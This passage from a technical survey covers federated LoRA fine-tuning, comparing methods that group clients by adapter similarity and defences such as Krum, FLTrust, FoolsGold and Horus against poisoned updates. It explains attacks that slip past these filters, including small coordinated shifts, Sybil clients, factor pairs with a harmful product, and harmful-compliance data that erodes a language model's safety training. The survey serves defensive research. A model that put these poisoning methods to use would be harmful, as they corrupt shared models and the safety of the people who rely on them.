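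This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Wagner and colleagues did not report separate cosines for A and B, and 500 iterations may have moved A far from its starting values. The softmax also contributed, since even if the cosines were computed from B alone, values of 0.8 and 0 would give weights that differ only by a factor of 2.2.

### One update with many factorisations

The other candidate is rotation. An adapter affects the model only through the product BA, and many pairs of factors have the same product. Suppose client 1 has learned

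B₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and A₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]],

while client 2 has learned

B₂ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Both products are the identity matrix, so the two clients have made exactly the same change to the model. Yet the cosine between B₁ and B₂ is 0, as is the cosine between A₁ and A₂. Client 2 has turned B by 90 degrees and turned A back by the same amount. If it had reversed the signs of both factors instead, the cosines would be −1 and the product would still be the same.

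Rotation probably did not cause the uniform matrix. It would have scrambled the pattern of collaborators by making clients with the same data look unrelated, but the finer-scale plots still showed that pattern. Rotation is also limited because all clients start with the same A and adjust B to fit it. If each client drew its own random A, rotation would be a serious problem.

Comparing the products avoids the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered this in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*, but preferred to compare B factors because multiplying out the full matrices takes a lot of computation. The server can compare the products with less computation, because the inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), and both matrices in brackets are only r by r. At rank 4, the server multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices and never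 builds a 768 by 768 one. In the example above, this gives a cosine of 1, as it should. The server needs both factors from every client.

### The client-specific signal in B

Wang and colleagues first checked which factor reflects a client's task. They gave two clients data from SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative) and two clients data from QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). After brief local training, clients with the same task had very similar B factors and clients with different tasks did not. The A factors showed no consistent relation to the task. The products BA showed much the same pattern as B.

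Their method, FedLEASE, uses this to sort clients into groups:

1. Each client trains an adapter alone for a few epochs and sends it to the server.
2. The server computes the distance between every two clients as d(i, j) = (1/|L|) Σ_l [1 − cos(B_i^l, B_j^l)], where l runs over the set of layers L.
3. It merges the closest clients into groups step by step, and tries every number of groups from two up to a limit.
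4. It keeps the number with the highest average silhouette score and averages the adapters within each group.

Step 2 takes one cosine per layer, so a layer with large entries cannot dominate the result, as it could if the server put all layers into one long list. The silhouette score in step 4 is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a client's average distance to the other clients in its group and b is its average distance to the clients in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap.

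In the main training phase, each client updates only its own group's adapter, but a small trained router can mix in the adapters of other groups. With four groups, the router has seven outputs, four for the client's own adapter and one for each of the other three. For each input, it uses the four highest-scoring outputs. Only three outputs lead to other groups' adapters, so the client's own adapter is always included.

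Wang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, with 16 clients and four tasks. Besides SST-2 and QNLI, they used two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP. The server settled on four groups, as many as there were tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | How clients share | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | One adapter for all | 82.23 |
| Individual adapters | One per client, with access to the others | 80.69 |
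| IFCA with LoRA | Groups that clients choose by loss | 84.48 |
| FedSA-LoRA | A common A and a private B | 84.60 |
| FedLEASE, fixed router | Groups by B, always two adapters per input | 85.91 |
| FedLEASE | Groups by B, one to four adapters per input | 87.76 |

The grouping accounts for only part of the gain. With a conventional router that always uses two adapters, FedLEASE was 1.3 points ahead of FedSA-LoRA, and the flexible router added another 1.9. The improvement was smaller for text generation with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where eight clients shared four tasks. FedLEASE scored 61.70 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, compared with 60.20 for FedSA-LoRA and 57.33 for FedIT.

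The silhouette scores were low even where the grouping worked. The highest were 0.107 for four groups and 0.097 for five. A score of 0.107 means that clients were on average only about 11% closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. As in the finer-scale plots of Wagner and colleagues, the differences were small but correctly ordered. A clustering algorithm can use them because it compares distances with one another.

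B also reflects the mix of labels a client holds. In a further test, 20 clients all had data from QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, but their proportions of yes and no differed widely. The server split them into two groups, one where every client had at least 70% of its examples in the first class and one where no client had more than 34%. This is a drawback if the aim is to find clients with the same subject matter, because clients with the same task can be put in different groups merely because one has more positive examples.

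### Distances between factors as heterogeneity grows

Yi and colleagues measured the same asymmetry with a single task. They divided SST-2 among 12 clients in increasingly unequal proportions of positive and negative reviews, and trained each client for four epochs from the same initial adapter. As the proportions became more unequal, the average cosine distance between the clients' B factors grew rapidly, while the distance between their A factors stayed small and changed little.

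Yi and colleagues conclude that A captures general information and B captures client-specific information. Their measurement does not quite establish this, because all clients started with the same random A. If training changes A only slightly, the distances between clients' A matrices stay small whatever those matrices have learned. Subtracting the initial A before computing the cosine would show whether the similarity comes from what the clients learned or from their shared starting point. This matters less for choosing collaborators, since B is the more informative factor in either case.

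Their own method, CF-LoRA, has three stages. For the first four rounds, clients train both factors, but the server averages only A and each client keeps its own B. Each client then uploads its B once, and the server computes the cosine between every pair and divides the clients into a preset number of groups. For the last 46 rounds, all clients freeze the common A and the server averages B within each group, so no cross terms arise. Repeatedly averaging A in the first stage also discourages clients from drifting into different rotations and so keeps their B factors comparable, a benefit the paper does not discuss.

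With 12 clients and RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), CF-LoRA reached an average accuracy of 90.51% on five test sets. Averaging both factors across all clients gave 89.00%. FedRot-LoRA, which rotates the clients' factors into alignment before averaging them, gave 89.25%. PACFL, which groups clients by comparing their data instead of their adapters, reached 89.18% when combined with FedIT.

Yi and colleagues also assigned clients to groups at random, a control missing from the FedLEASE study. The task in MNLI, the source of the first two columns, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

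| Grouping | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | MRPC | QQP | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.24 | 86.46 | 84.06 | 89.13 | 94.05 | 87.99 |
| K-means on B | 86.10 | 86.54 | 89.70 | 89.00 | 94.05 | 89.08 |
| Spectral clustering on B | 85.91 | 87.58 | 86.27 | 88.69 | 94.28 | 88.55 |
| Hierarchical clustering on B | 87.72 | 87.11 | 91.17 | 91.35 | 95.20 | 90.51 |

Hierarchical clustering beat random groups by 2.5 points, which is good evidence that B contains useful information about which clients to work with, though more than half of that gain comes from MRPC. The choice of algorithm also made nearly as much difference as the signal. K-means and spectral clustering, using the same B factors, both did slightly worse than random groups on QQP and matched MNLI. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got similar results from spectral clustering (87.62%) and hierarchical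 clustering (87.76%). Their clients had entirely different tasks, which probably made the groups easier to find.

CF-LoRA's largest advantage came with the most unequal division of the data, where it reached 93.94% accuracy, compared with 78.37% for a single shared adapter. The 93.94% should be interpreted with some care because each client's test set had the same label proportions as its training set, and the tasks have only two or three labels. A client with almost only positive reviews can score well by labelling every review positive, and a group of such clients will learn to do so. This would explain why CF-LoRA was more accurate here than in the easier setting.

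### Comparing subspaces and representations

Some methods replace the cosine with a measure that rotation does not affect. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *HiLoRA*, compare the spaces that the columns of two B factors span, which are the output directions in which each adapter can change the layer. The server computes an orthonormal basis U_i for each client's space and then the distance

d(i, j) = 1 − (1/r) ‖U_iᵀU_j‖²,

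where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is 0 if the spaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. Multiplying B by a rotation changes its columns but not the space they span, so the distance stays the same.

HiLoRA gives each client three adapters: one common to all clients, one for its group and one of its own. Peng and colleagues tested it on image classification with a vision transformer. Replacing k-means on the cosine between full updates with subspace clustering raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.8% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and from 85.4% to 86.0% on DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of image. This replacement changed both the distance and the clustering algorithm, and the results of Yi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm alone could make this much difference.

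The same distance can be used to assign a new client to a group. The client takes a few gradient steps, compares the resulting subspace with those of the existing groups, and loads the adapters of the closest group. On CIFAR-100, such clients reached 81.1% without further training, while the best competing method reached 78.8% after five epochs of training.

The subspace distance ignores direction as well as rotation. If two clients share the same A but one has B and the other has −B, their updates are exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. Their subspaces still coincide, so the distance is 0. A client that had learned the reverse of everyone else's task could therefore look like an ideal partner. The cosine between the products of A and B is unaffected by rotation and still distinguishes opposite updates.

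*Communication-Efficient and Personalized Federated Foundation Model Fine-Tuning via Tri-Matrix Adaptation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares clients by what part of their adapters does to an input. The method inserts an r × r matrix C between the two LoRA factors. Clients send only C, which at rank 8 is 64 numbers for each adapted weight matrix. The server passes the same random vectors through two clients' C matrices and records, for each client, how similar the outputs are to one another. It then compares the two patterns of similarity using centred kernel alignment. The result stays the same if the outputs of C are rotated, but changes if its inputs are rotated. Because clients train the surrounding factors separately, the inputs to their C matrices may not correspond. The method also adds a second term based on the clients' data distributions, so its overall accuracy does not show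 how well the comparison of C works by itself.

### Pairwise differences and contaminated clients

These methods all look for clients whose updates resemble one another. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, use a looser criterion. They treat clients as compatible if their A factors span nearly the same space, however much their B factors differ, and call every other client contaminated, whether it is malicious or just unrelated. By this standard, an SST-2 client and a QNLI client could work together even though FedLEASE would put them in different groups.

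The CLAIR method needs only the clients' fine-tuned weights, not the base model. If clients 1 and 2 share A, their weights are W₀ + B₁A and W₀ + B₂A. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the base model W₀ and leaves (B₁ − B₂)A, which lies in the shared space.

Suppose a layer has three weights, which are (5, 5, 5) in the base model. Compatible clients change only the first weight.

| Client | Weights | Difference from client 1 |
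|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (8, 5, 5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 5, 5) | (−3, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (5, 5, 9) | (−1, 0, 4) |

Once the server has identified the first position as the shared one, it can ignore that position. The differences among clients 1, 2 and 3 are then zero, while every difference that involves client 4 has a 4 in the last position.

In practice the server has to discover the shared space. It stacks the differences between all pairs of clients into one tall matrix D and looks for two matrices, L and S, that add up to approximately D. It does so by minimising

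½ Σ_g ω_g ‖D_g − L_g − S_g‖² + λ_L ‖L‖_* + λ_S Σ_g ‖S_g‖,

where g runs over the pairs and ω_g is a weight for each pair. The term ‖L‖_* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it makes L low-rank, so that its rows lie in a small common space. The last term pushes whole blocks of S to zero, so S is non-zero only for those pairs that do not fit the common space. The server then removes the part of each difference that lies in the space it has found. If what remains is below a threshold, the pair counts as compatible, and the server keeps each client that is compatible with at least half of the others.

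Each client that passes gets a refined model that combines its own weights inside the shared space with the average of all accepted clients' weights outside it. In the example, client 1 would keep its 6 and average the other two positions with clients 2 and 3, which reduces random error where the clients should agree. With nine compatible clients, weight matrices 768 columns wide and rank-4 adapters, each client's expected squared error would fall by 88%, assuming that errors are independent, equally large and evenly spread over all directions, and that the server knows the shared space exactly.

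He and colleagues prove that CLAIR finds the exact shared space if there is no noise, and that with noise its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of clients K grows. They also prove that the vote identifies the right clients if more than half are compatible and every contaminated client differs from every compatible one outside the shared space.

The conditions for finding the space are much stricter than a simple majority, however, and imply that fewer than 1 in 16r of the pairs may involve a contaminated client. With K clients, a single contaminated client appears in 2/K of all pairs, so the theorem covers one only if there are more than 32r clients, or 128 at rank 4. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. He and colleagues designed their simulations with 5, 10 or 20 clients, 40% of them contaminated, so any success there would go well beyond what the theorems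 guarantee.

Their test on a neural network was small. Clients used LoRA to fine-tune a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to copy sequences of text. CLAIR detected the contaminated client, and the other clients' models made more accurate predictions than with local fine-tuning or FedAvg. Copying is a simple task with a clear right answer, so the test shows that the method can run on a Transformer but is weak evidence of how well it would work for clients with ordinary, messy text.

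CLAIR also depends on clients training their own A factors. If everyone uses the same frozen A, as in the third stage of CF-LoRA, every difference between clients lies in the shared space, and the method can neither detect a contaminated client nor improve anyone's model. Even without a frozen A, a client with weights of (500, 5, 5) would pass the vote in the example. The refined models would be safe, because the other clients average only the last two positions with it, but a server that used the vote to decide whom to admit to FedAvg would include the 500 in the average.

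### What the negative result covers

Wagner and colleagues therefore reported the failure of one way of measuring weight similarity, which takes the cosine over both factors and all layers at once and applies a softmax without a temperature. FedLEASE and CF-LoRA compared only B, and they sorted clients into groups instead of computing graded trust weights. Because they made both changes, their success does not show which mattered more. None of these studies repeated the original language-modelling experiment with a cosine over B and a suitable temperature. That test would take little extra work, since it requires no new training method and the perplexities for the other two signals already exist.

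Apart from CLAIR, the methods in these studies were tested only with honest clients whose labels were correct. In the QQP experiment, a client with 90% positive examples would appear to have 10% if it had swapped its labels, and the server would probably put it in the wrong group. If several clients made the same mistake, they could form their own group and reinforce one another's errors.

A dishonest client can exploit weight similarity, because having weights similar to those of other clients is not evidence of useful data. It could send back a slightly altered copy of a B factor it had received and look like an excellent partner. In CF-LoRA, the server also assigns groups only once, after the fourth round, so a client that behaves well until then keeps its place for the remaining 46 rounds, whatever it sends.

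## Weight comparisons as a filter for poisoned updates

Researchers were comparing clients' updates to keep attackers out years before anyone compared LoRA factors to find partners. They designed robust aggregation rules, which limit how far a minority of clients can move the combined update. Most of these rules are meant for a server that builds one global model, and most treat an update that differs from the others as suspect.

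### Krum, the median and FLTrust

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in 2017. The server has n updates and assumes that at most f of them come from attackers. It gives each client i the score

K(i) = Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²,

where N(i) contains the n − f − 2 other clients whose updates are closest to Δ_i. It then applies the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Both assume that honest updates lie close together, so that an attacker who sends something very different ends up far from everyone.

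The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed in 2018, combine the clients' values for each parameter separately, without identifying the attackers. The median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and few lowest values and averages the rest.

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on this data to get a reference update Δ₀, and then scores each client by

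t_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ₀)).

The combined update is

Δ = Σ_i t_i (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δ_i‖) Δ_i / Σ_i t_i.

An update that points away from the reference has a negative cosine, so it gets a weight of zero. The ratio of lengths rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a client can't increase its influence by sending a larger one.

Dividing each score t_i by the sum of all the scores gives trust weights based on weight similarity. A client without a server could also compute these weights, using its own update as the reference. The cosine signal that Wagner and colleagues tested lacks both of FLTrust's safeguards. Its softmax gives every client some weight, and nothing limits the size of the updates being weighted.

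In an invented example with two parameters, clients 1 to 4 are honest, but client 4 has unusual data. The server assumes one attacker, so each Krum score uses the two nearest updates. The server's clean data gives the reference (2, 1).

| | Update | Krum score | FLTrust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.89 |
| Client 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Client 3 | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.99 |
| Client 4 | (0, 3) | 21 | 0.45 |
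| Attacker | (−10, −10) | 509 | 0 |

The honest clients' average is (1.75, 1.25). Plain averaging over all five clients gives (−0.6, −1), so one attacker has reversed the direction of training. The other four rules all stop the attack. Krum picks client 2's update, (2, 1), and the median happens to give the same result. The trimmed mean, which drops one value at each end, gives (1.33, 0.67), and FLTrust gives (1.83, 0.81).

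Now suppose the attacker sends (2, −1) instead. Its Krum score is 5 and its FLTrust score is 0.60, both better than client 4's. If the server uses Multi-Krum and averages the best four updates, it drops client 4, which is honest, and keeps the attacker. The average is (2.25, 0.25), so the second parameter rises by 0.25 instead of 1.25. FLTrust's result for that parameter falls from 0.81 to 0.53. The median still gives (2, 1), but only because the attack is small and there is one attacker.

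### Attacks inside the honest spread

Attack research after Krum roughly followed this example. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues published *A Little Is Enough* (LIE), an attack that makes changes small enough to pass for ordinary variation between clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 Min-Max attack looks for the most damaging update within a bounded distance of the honest ones.

Small changes can do serious damage because they add up when they all go in the same direction. Suppose the honest values of one parameter have a standard deviation of σ, and two clients out of ten always send a value one σ below the honest average. They shift the plain average by 0.2σ per round. Random variation among the eight honest clients moves it by about 0.28σ, which is enough to hide the shift in any single round. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 20σ, but the random variation adds up to only 2.8σ if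 it is independent from round to round. The real drift would be smaller, because the honest clients' updates would partly correct the model as it got worse. But if the honest clients' data differ more and σ doubles, the attackers can double their shift without standing out more.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, measured how much protection the older rules give against such attacks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 20 clients. The attackers decided in each round whether to attack or to behave honestly. These are the accuracies in percent:

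| Rule | No attack | 10% attackers, LIE | 10% attackers, Min-Max | 60% attackers, LIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.03 | 37.07 | 43.29 | 16.84 |
| Krum | 73.46 | 73.25 | 71.36 | 17.16 |
| Median | 62.13 | 31.89 | 32.63 | 16.46 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.19 | 36.19 | 38.19 | 16.65 |
| FLTrust | 80.56 | 56.48 | 53.44 | 20.19 |
| EnCAgg | 81.57 | 81.01 | 80.58 | 80.69 |

With two attackers among the 20 clients, the median and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Krum performed well under attack, but it lowered the score by almost 9 points when there were no attackers, because it discards all but one client's update in every round. The loss was larger in a test on news recommendation with 50 clients, where Krum reached an AUC of only 52.91 without attackers, compared with 65.20 for plain averaging. Random guessing scores 50, so an attack could do little further damage to Krum's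 result.

Once attackers can form a majority, any rule that looks for the largest or densest group of updates may select the attackers' group. FLTrust avoids this problem because its reference does not depend on what the clients send. Against a third attack, originally designed for news recommendation, it reached 79.44% on CIFAR-10 when 60% of clients were attackers. Against LIE it fell to 20.19%, probably because LIE's updates still pointed broadly in the right direction.

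EnCAgg's results depend on the strong assumption that the server already knows at least two clients that are certainly honest. It projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, groups them by density, and keeps the group around the known honest clients. A second round of grouping tries to recover honest updates that lie just outside. A consortium of hospitals might have two members that it trusts fully, but the operator of a phone keyboard probably could not name two such clients. EnCAgg was also tested against an attacker who knew the rule and hid its changes in the directions that the projection discards. With 60% attackers, accuracy in that test was 94.67%, compared with 73.11% for plain averaging. As usual in this literature, the comparison comes from the people proposing the defence.

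Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, report that compromised clients bypassed eight defences across six datasets without coordinating, though clean data held by the server helped the defence. They object that a server holding client data breaks a basic principle of federated learning. For language models, using public text might avoid that objection, but FLTrust would then favour clients whose data resembled that text. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, report an attack designed for language models, in which updates modelled on honest ones lowered accuracy by up to 26% while passing filters based on distance and cosine similarity.

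### Honest clients with unusual data

Heterogeneity weakens these filters because it lets malicious updates differ more from the rest without standing out, and it makes some honest clients look like attackers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, tested the older rules at three levels of heterogeneity, with ten clients of which two were attackers. Under the LIE attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy with Krum fell from 36.46% to 27.50% between the least and the most unequal division of the data. It fell from 40.90% to 31.81% with the median, and from 40.06% to 24.69% with the trimmed mean. Unequal data lowers accuracy even when every client is honest, and the comparison does not include attack-free runs at each level, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from weaker filtering.

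The second problem is harder to see in average accuracy. If client 4 in the invented example is the only one with Catalan text, Krum will reject its updates round after round because no other client sends similar ones. The global model will then stay bad at Catalan, while its average accuracy on the other clients' data may look fine. A server could tolerate more distant updates, but it would then also admit attackers who send updates at the same distance.

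Letting each client set its own trust weights makes this less damaging, because a Spanish client can still give the Catalan one a high weight. But a client with unusual data may treat all the others as suspicious.

### Clients that are too alike

Sybil attacks, in which one attacker controls many clients, are especially dangerous for rules that trust the majority. In the five-client example, if three clients sent identical updates, each would have two neighbours at distance zero and get a perfect Krum score of 0, whatever the updates contained.

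According to Mouri and colleagues, poisoning attackers typically need to control about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million phones. Running fake clients on emulators or virtual machines is much cheaper than compromising real phones, but a system that verifies its clients may detect them.

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, reverses Krum's assumption by treating close similarity between updates as a sign of an attack. It keeps a history of each client's updates, computes the cosine similarity between every pair of histories, and reduces the influence of clients whose updates consistently point in nearly the same direction. The reasoning is that honest clients have different data and so produce varied updates, while the fake clients controlled by one attacker in a Sybil attack are trained toward the same objective.

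However, honest clients with the same kind of data also produce similar updates. The clustering methods described above would group these clients together, but FoolsGold could treat them as attackers. A client cannot tell from high cosine similarity alone whether another client is a good partner or one of an attacker's copies.

There is some evidence of this with language models. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights that several defences gave to five honest clients and two attackers. FoolsGold suppressed both attackers, but with both language models it also reduced one honest client's weight to almost zero for most of the 50 rounds. An attacker who controls many clients can also avoid the rule by making those clients' updates less alike.

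### Damage that appears only in the product

LoRA adds another problem because clients usually send the factors A and B separately. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that an attacker can send two factors that each look ordinary but have a harmful product.

Simple arithmetic shows why separate checks can miss this. Suppose again that the factors are single numbers. One honest client has B = 3 and A = 1, and another has B = 1 and A = 3, so both have a product of 3. A third client with B = 3 and A = 3 is within the honest range on each factor, but its product is 9. With full matrices, the product can also point in a different direction from every honest client's product.

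Dong and colleagues tested three defences against such an attack:

| Defence | Attackers detected | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of each factor | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.0% | 13.65% |

Spectral Signatures flags updates that stand out along the main directions of variation. Here it only did harm, because it flagged roughly one in seven honest clients and no attackers.

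The evidence on how much damage the attack does is less clear. For ChatGLM-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 21.3 to 70.1 and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, fell from 0.76 to 0.57. For the largest model, LLaMA-33B, perplexity roughly doubled but BLEU did not change. The results for LLaMA-13B are inconsistent, as the paper's text reports a fall in BLEU from 0.83 to 0.71, while its results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

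The remedy that Dong and colleagues suggest is to check the product as well. They warn that this gives up part of LoRA's efficiency, but the cost need not be high. The inner product of two clients' products requires only r by r matrices, as described above for finding related clients, and distances follow from inner products:

‖P_i − P_j‖² = ⟨P_i, P_i⟩ + ⟨P_j, P_j⟩ − 2⟨P_i, P_j⟩,

where P_i is the product B_iA_i. A server could therefore compute every distance that Krum needs without building a single full matrix.

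Checking each client's product of B and A is still not enough if the server averages A and B separately. With ten clients, the product of the averages contains 100 combinations of a B with an A. Only ten of them are products that a client submitted, so the other 90 go unchecked. Freezing the same A for all clients removes these cross terms. Even then, the check would miss any attack that keeps the product within the spread of honest clients' products.

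### Horus and the more stable factor

Horus, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose in their 2025 study, excludes clients based only on their A factors. B carries much more information about a client's data, so it varies widely between honest clients, and a filter based on it rejects too many of them. In the experiments, A varied much less between honest clients, and the attackers' A factors still differed slightly from the honest ones.

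Horus does not compare the entries of A directly. It computes the singular values σ₁, …, σ_r, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions, and reduces them to two numbers. The first, R, is the share of the total that the five largest values hold. The second is the entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is σ_i divided by the sum of all singular values. At rank 8, eight equal values give R = 0.625 and H = 2.08. If one value dominates, R approaches 1 and H approaches 0. A client's score is

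S = λ |(1 − R) − μ_R| + (1 − λ) |(H − μ_H) / σ_H|,

where μ_R is the average of 1 − R over the clients in that round, and μ_H and σ_H are the average and standard deviation of the entropy. A client gets a high score if its A is unusually concentrated or unusually spread out. The server drops the clients above a percentile threshold and averages the rest, giving more weight to those whose main direction agrees with that of the previous global adapter.

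The tests used image classifiers, not language models. Ten clients trained two very different kinds of network, with rank-8 adapters on the first and last layers only. From round 20 of 200, two of the clients carried out one of six attacks. Across three datasets, six attacks and three levels of heterogeneity, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 cases. Under the LIE attack on CIFAR-10 with the least heterogeneous data, it reached 50.26%, compared with 48.39% for the next best defence. On average, it beat the strongest competitor by 2.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.29 points on CIFAR-100.

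In another test, the authors changed only the factor used for detection. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.37% with A, 37.60% with B and 39.77% with both. Adding B to A made detection worse, which is fairly direct evidence that B's variation among honest clients interferes with it. These figures come from a single attack, although the authors say that others gave the same pattern.

The detection score ignores B, so a client that trains A honestly and sends a harmful B gets the same score as an honest client. Multiplying a matrix by −1 also leaves its singular values unchanged. The averaging step is meant to help against updates with a reversed direction, but its weight uses the absolute value of an inner product, so a client that reverses a whole factor keeps the same weight.

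The paper gives the 95th percentile as an example threshold. With ten clients and distinct scores, a server using this threshold excludes exactly one client in every round, even when there is no attack, so it can never exclude two attackers in the same round. The best value of λ was 0.7 for attacks that concentrate their changes in a few directions and 0.3 for attacks that spread them out, but a server will not usually know which kind to expect.

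### HMP-GAE and groups of clients

The defence that Li and colleagues propose, HMP-GAE, does score the product. For each client, the server computes how far BA has moved from the current global product. It then works in four steps:

1. A small neural network compresses each client's update into a short list of numbers, using the client's history as well.
2. The server forms one group per client, made up of that client and those with the most similar updates. A client can belong to several groups.
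3. Clients in the same group exchange information inside a second network, which then tries to reconstruct from the result who belongs to which group and who is connected to whom.
4. A client gets a penalty ζ that grows with the errors in its reconstruction and with any sudden change from the previous round. Its weight is proportional to its amount of data times exp(−ζ/τ), where τ is a temperature.

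An attacker may resemble each honest client closely enough to pass pairwise checks but still not fit the pattern of the groups. The last step applies the usual softmax to a more elaborate score.

Li and colleagues tested it with two small language models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1.2 billion. Two of seven clients were attackers, or 29%. The tasks were to sort news articles into four topics and questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over 50 rounds:

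| Defence | News, Qwen | News, Llama | Yahoo, Qwen | Yahoo, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.68 | 89.16 | 54.13 | 62.52 |
| FoolsGold | 88.00 | 89.63 | 60.40 | 65.51 |
| FLTrust | 87.47 | 90.23 | 56.54 | 64.64 |
| HMP-GAE | 88.95 | 91.44 | 61.12 | 66.54 |

HMP-GAE came first in all four columns, but its lead over the next best defence was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. The comparison includes neither plain averaging under attack nor a run without attackers, so it does not show how much damage the attack did or how much any defence prevented. The figures are averages over all of training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if the final models are equally good.

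The trust weights are stronger evidence. On the news task, HMP-GAE reduced both attackers' weights to about zero and kept them there, while all five honest clients kept stable positive weights. Multi-Krum sometimes gave an attacker a weight of 0.20, the same as each honest client it selected. Under FLTrust, the attackers' weights overlapped with those of honest clients. The test was small, though, with the same two attackers among seven clients throughout, and an attacker who knew how the scoring worked might do better.

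Grouping clients raised accuracy by only 0.26 to 1.39 points over a version that used only pairwise connections, but it also made predictions more certain and lowered perplexity.

HMP-GAE scores the products, but the server then averages the factors, so the result still includes unchecked combinations of one client's B with another's A, which could matter in practice. Each client's weight also depends on how much data it has. If the server can't verify that amount, an attacker can claim ten times as much data and get ten times the weight before scaling. EnCAgg leaves data size out of its average for this reason.

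### Harmful data and ordinary training

All these defences look for something unusual in the weights, but the attack on safety training that Ye and colleagues studied leaves very little to find. The malicious clients follow the protocol and train normally, using data that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. Software can produce this data without human effort. The clients don't tamper with the update after training, so its size and internal structure are those of an ordinary update. This helps explain why existing defences recovered so little of the model's safety in the study's tests.

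A threshold strict enough to reject the malicious clients would probably also reject many honest ones. Testing how the model responds to harmful requests is more relevant than comparing weights because it measures the behaviour directly.

Ye and colleagues propose extra safety training, for which the server can generate examples with the language model it already has instead of collecting them. But the training repairs only the behaviour that the examples cover, so it may well restore refusals while leaving a backdoor or a planted falsehood in place.

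## Validation performance as a guide to useful collaborators

The validation signal scores client j's model by its loss on client i's held-out data, so client i can choose its target domain by choosing what data to hold out. If a client has only business articles to train on but needs a model for sports news, it can hold out a few sports articles and will favour partners whose models predict those articles well. Weight similarity would instead lead it to other business clients.

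Wagner and colleagues took their validation signal from FedFomo but replaced its formula with a softmax. Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) introduced FedFomo in *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*. In FedFomo, the server stores each client's model separately instead of averaging the models. Each client downloads some of these models, tests them on its held-out data and combines them with its own weights.

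### From a gradient step to a weight

Write θ for client i's model before its latest local training, θ_n for a model it has downloaded, and L for the loss on its held-out data. The client can move part of the way towards θ_n:

φ(w) = θ + w(θ_n − θ).

At w = 0 the client keeps its model, and at w = 1 it replaces it with θ_n. Gradient descent would choose w from the slope of the loss at w = 0. FedFomo estimates this slope from the two ends of the path, as if the loss changed in a straight line between them:

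dL/dw ≈ L(θ_n) − L(θ).

This is the first-order approximation in the paper's title. The derivation then sets the move towards θ_n, which is w_n(θ_n − θ), equal to a gradient step of −α dL/dw, where α is the step size. Solving for the weight gives

w_n = (L(θ) − L(θ_n)) / ‖θ_n − θ‖,

where α is missing because it cancels when the client scales the weights to sum to one. The last step is loose. One side of the equation is a vector and the other a number, so the formula divides by the vector's length.

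The numerator is the drop in client i's loss. If it is negative, the client sets the weight to zero. The client weights its own newly trained model by the same rule, so that model also gets zero if local training has raised the held-out loss. If no model improves on θ, the client keeps θ.

Because w_n divides the drop in loss by the distance between the models, the move w_n(θ_n − θ) has a length equal to the drop in loss. Two partners that lower the loss equally therefore move the client's model by the same amount, even if one partner's model is much farther away.

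The straight-line estimate can be wrong. Suppose a model has a single parameter x and the client's loss is x². The client is at 2, with a loss of 4, and a partner is at −3, with a loss of 9. Taking the full move to the partner as one unit, FedFomo estimates the slope as 9 − 4 = 5 and so gives the partner no weight. The true slope at the client's position is −20, and moving a fifth of the way towards the partner would cut the loss from 4 to 1.

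### Three peers, one of them harmful

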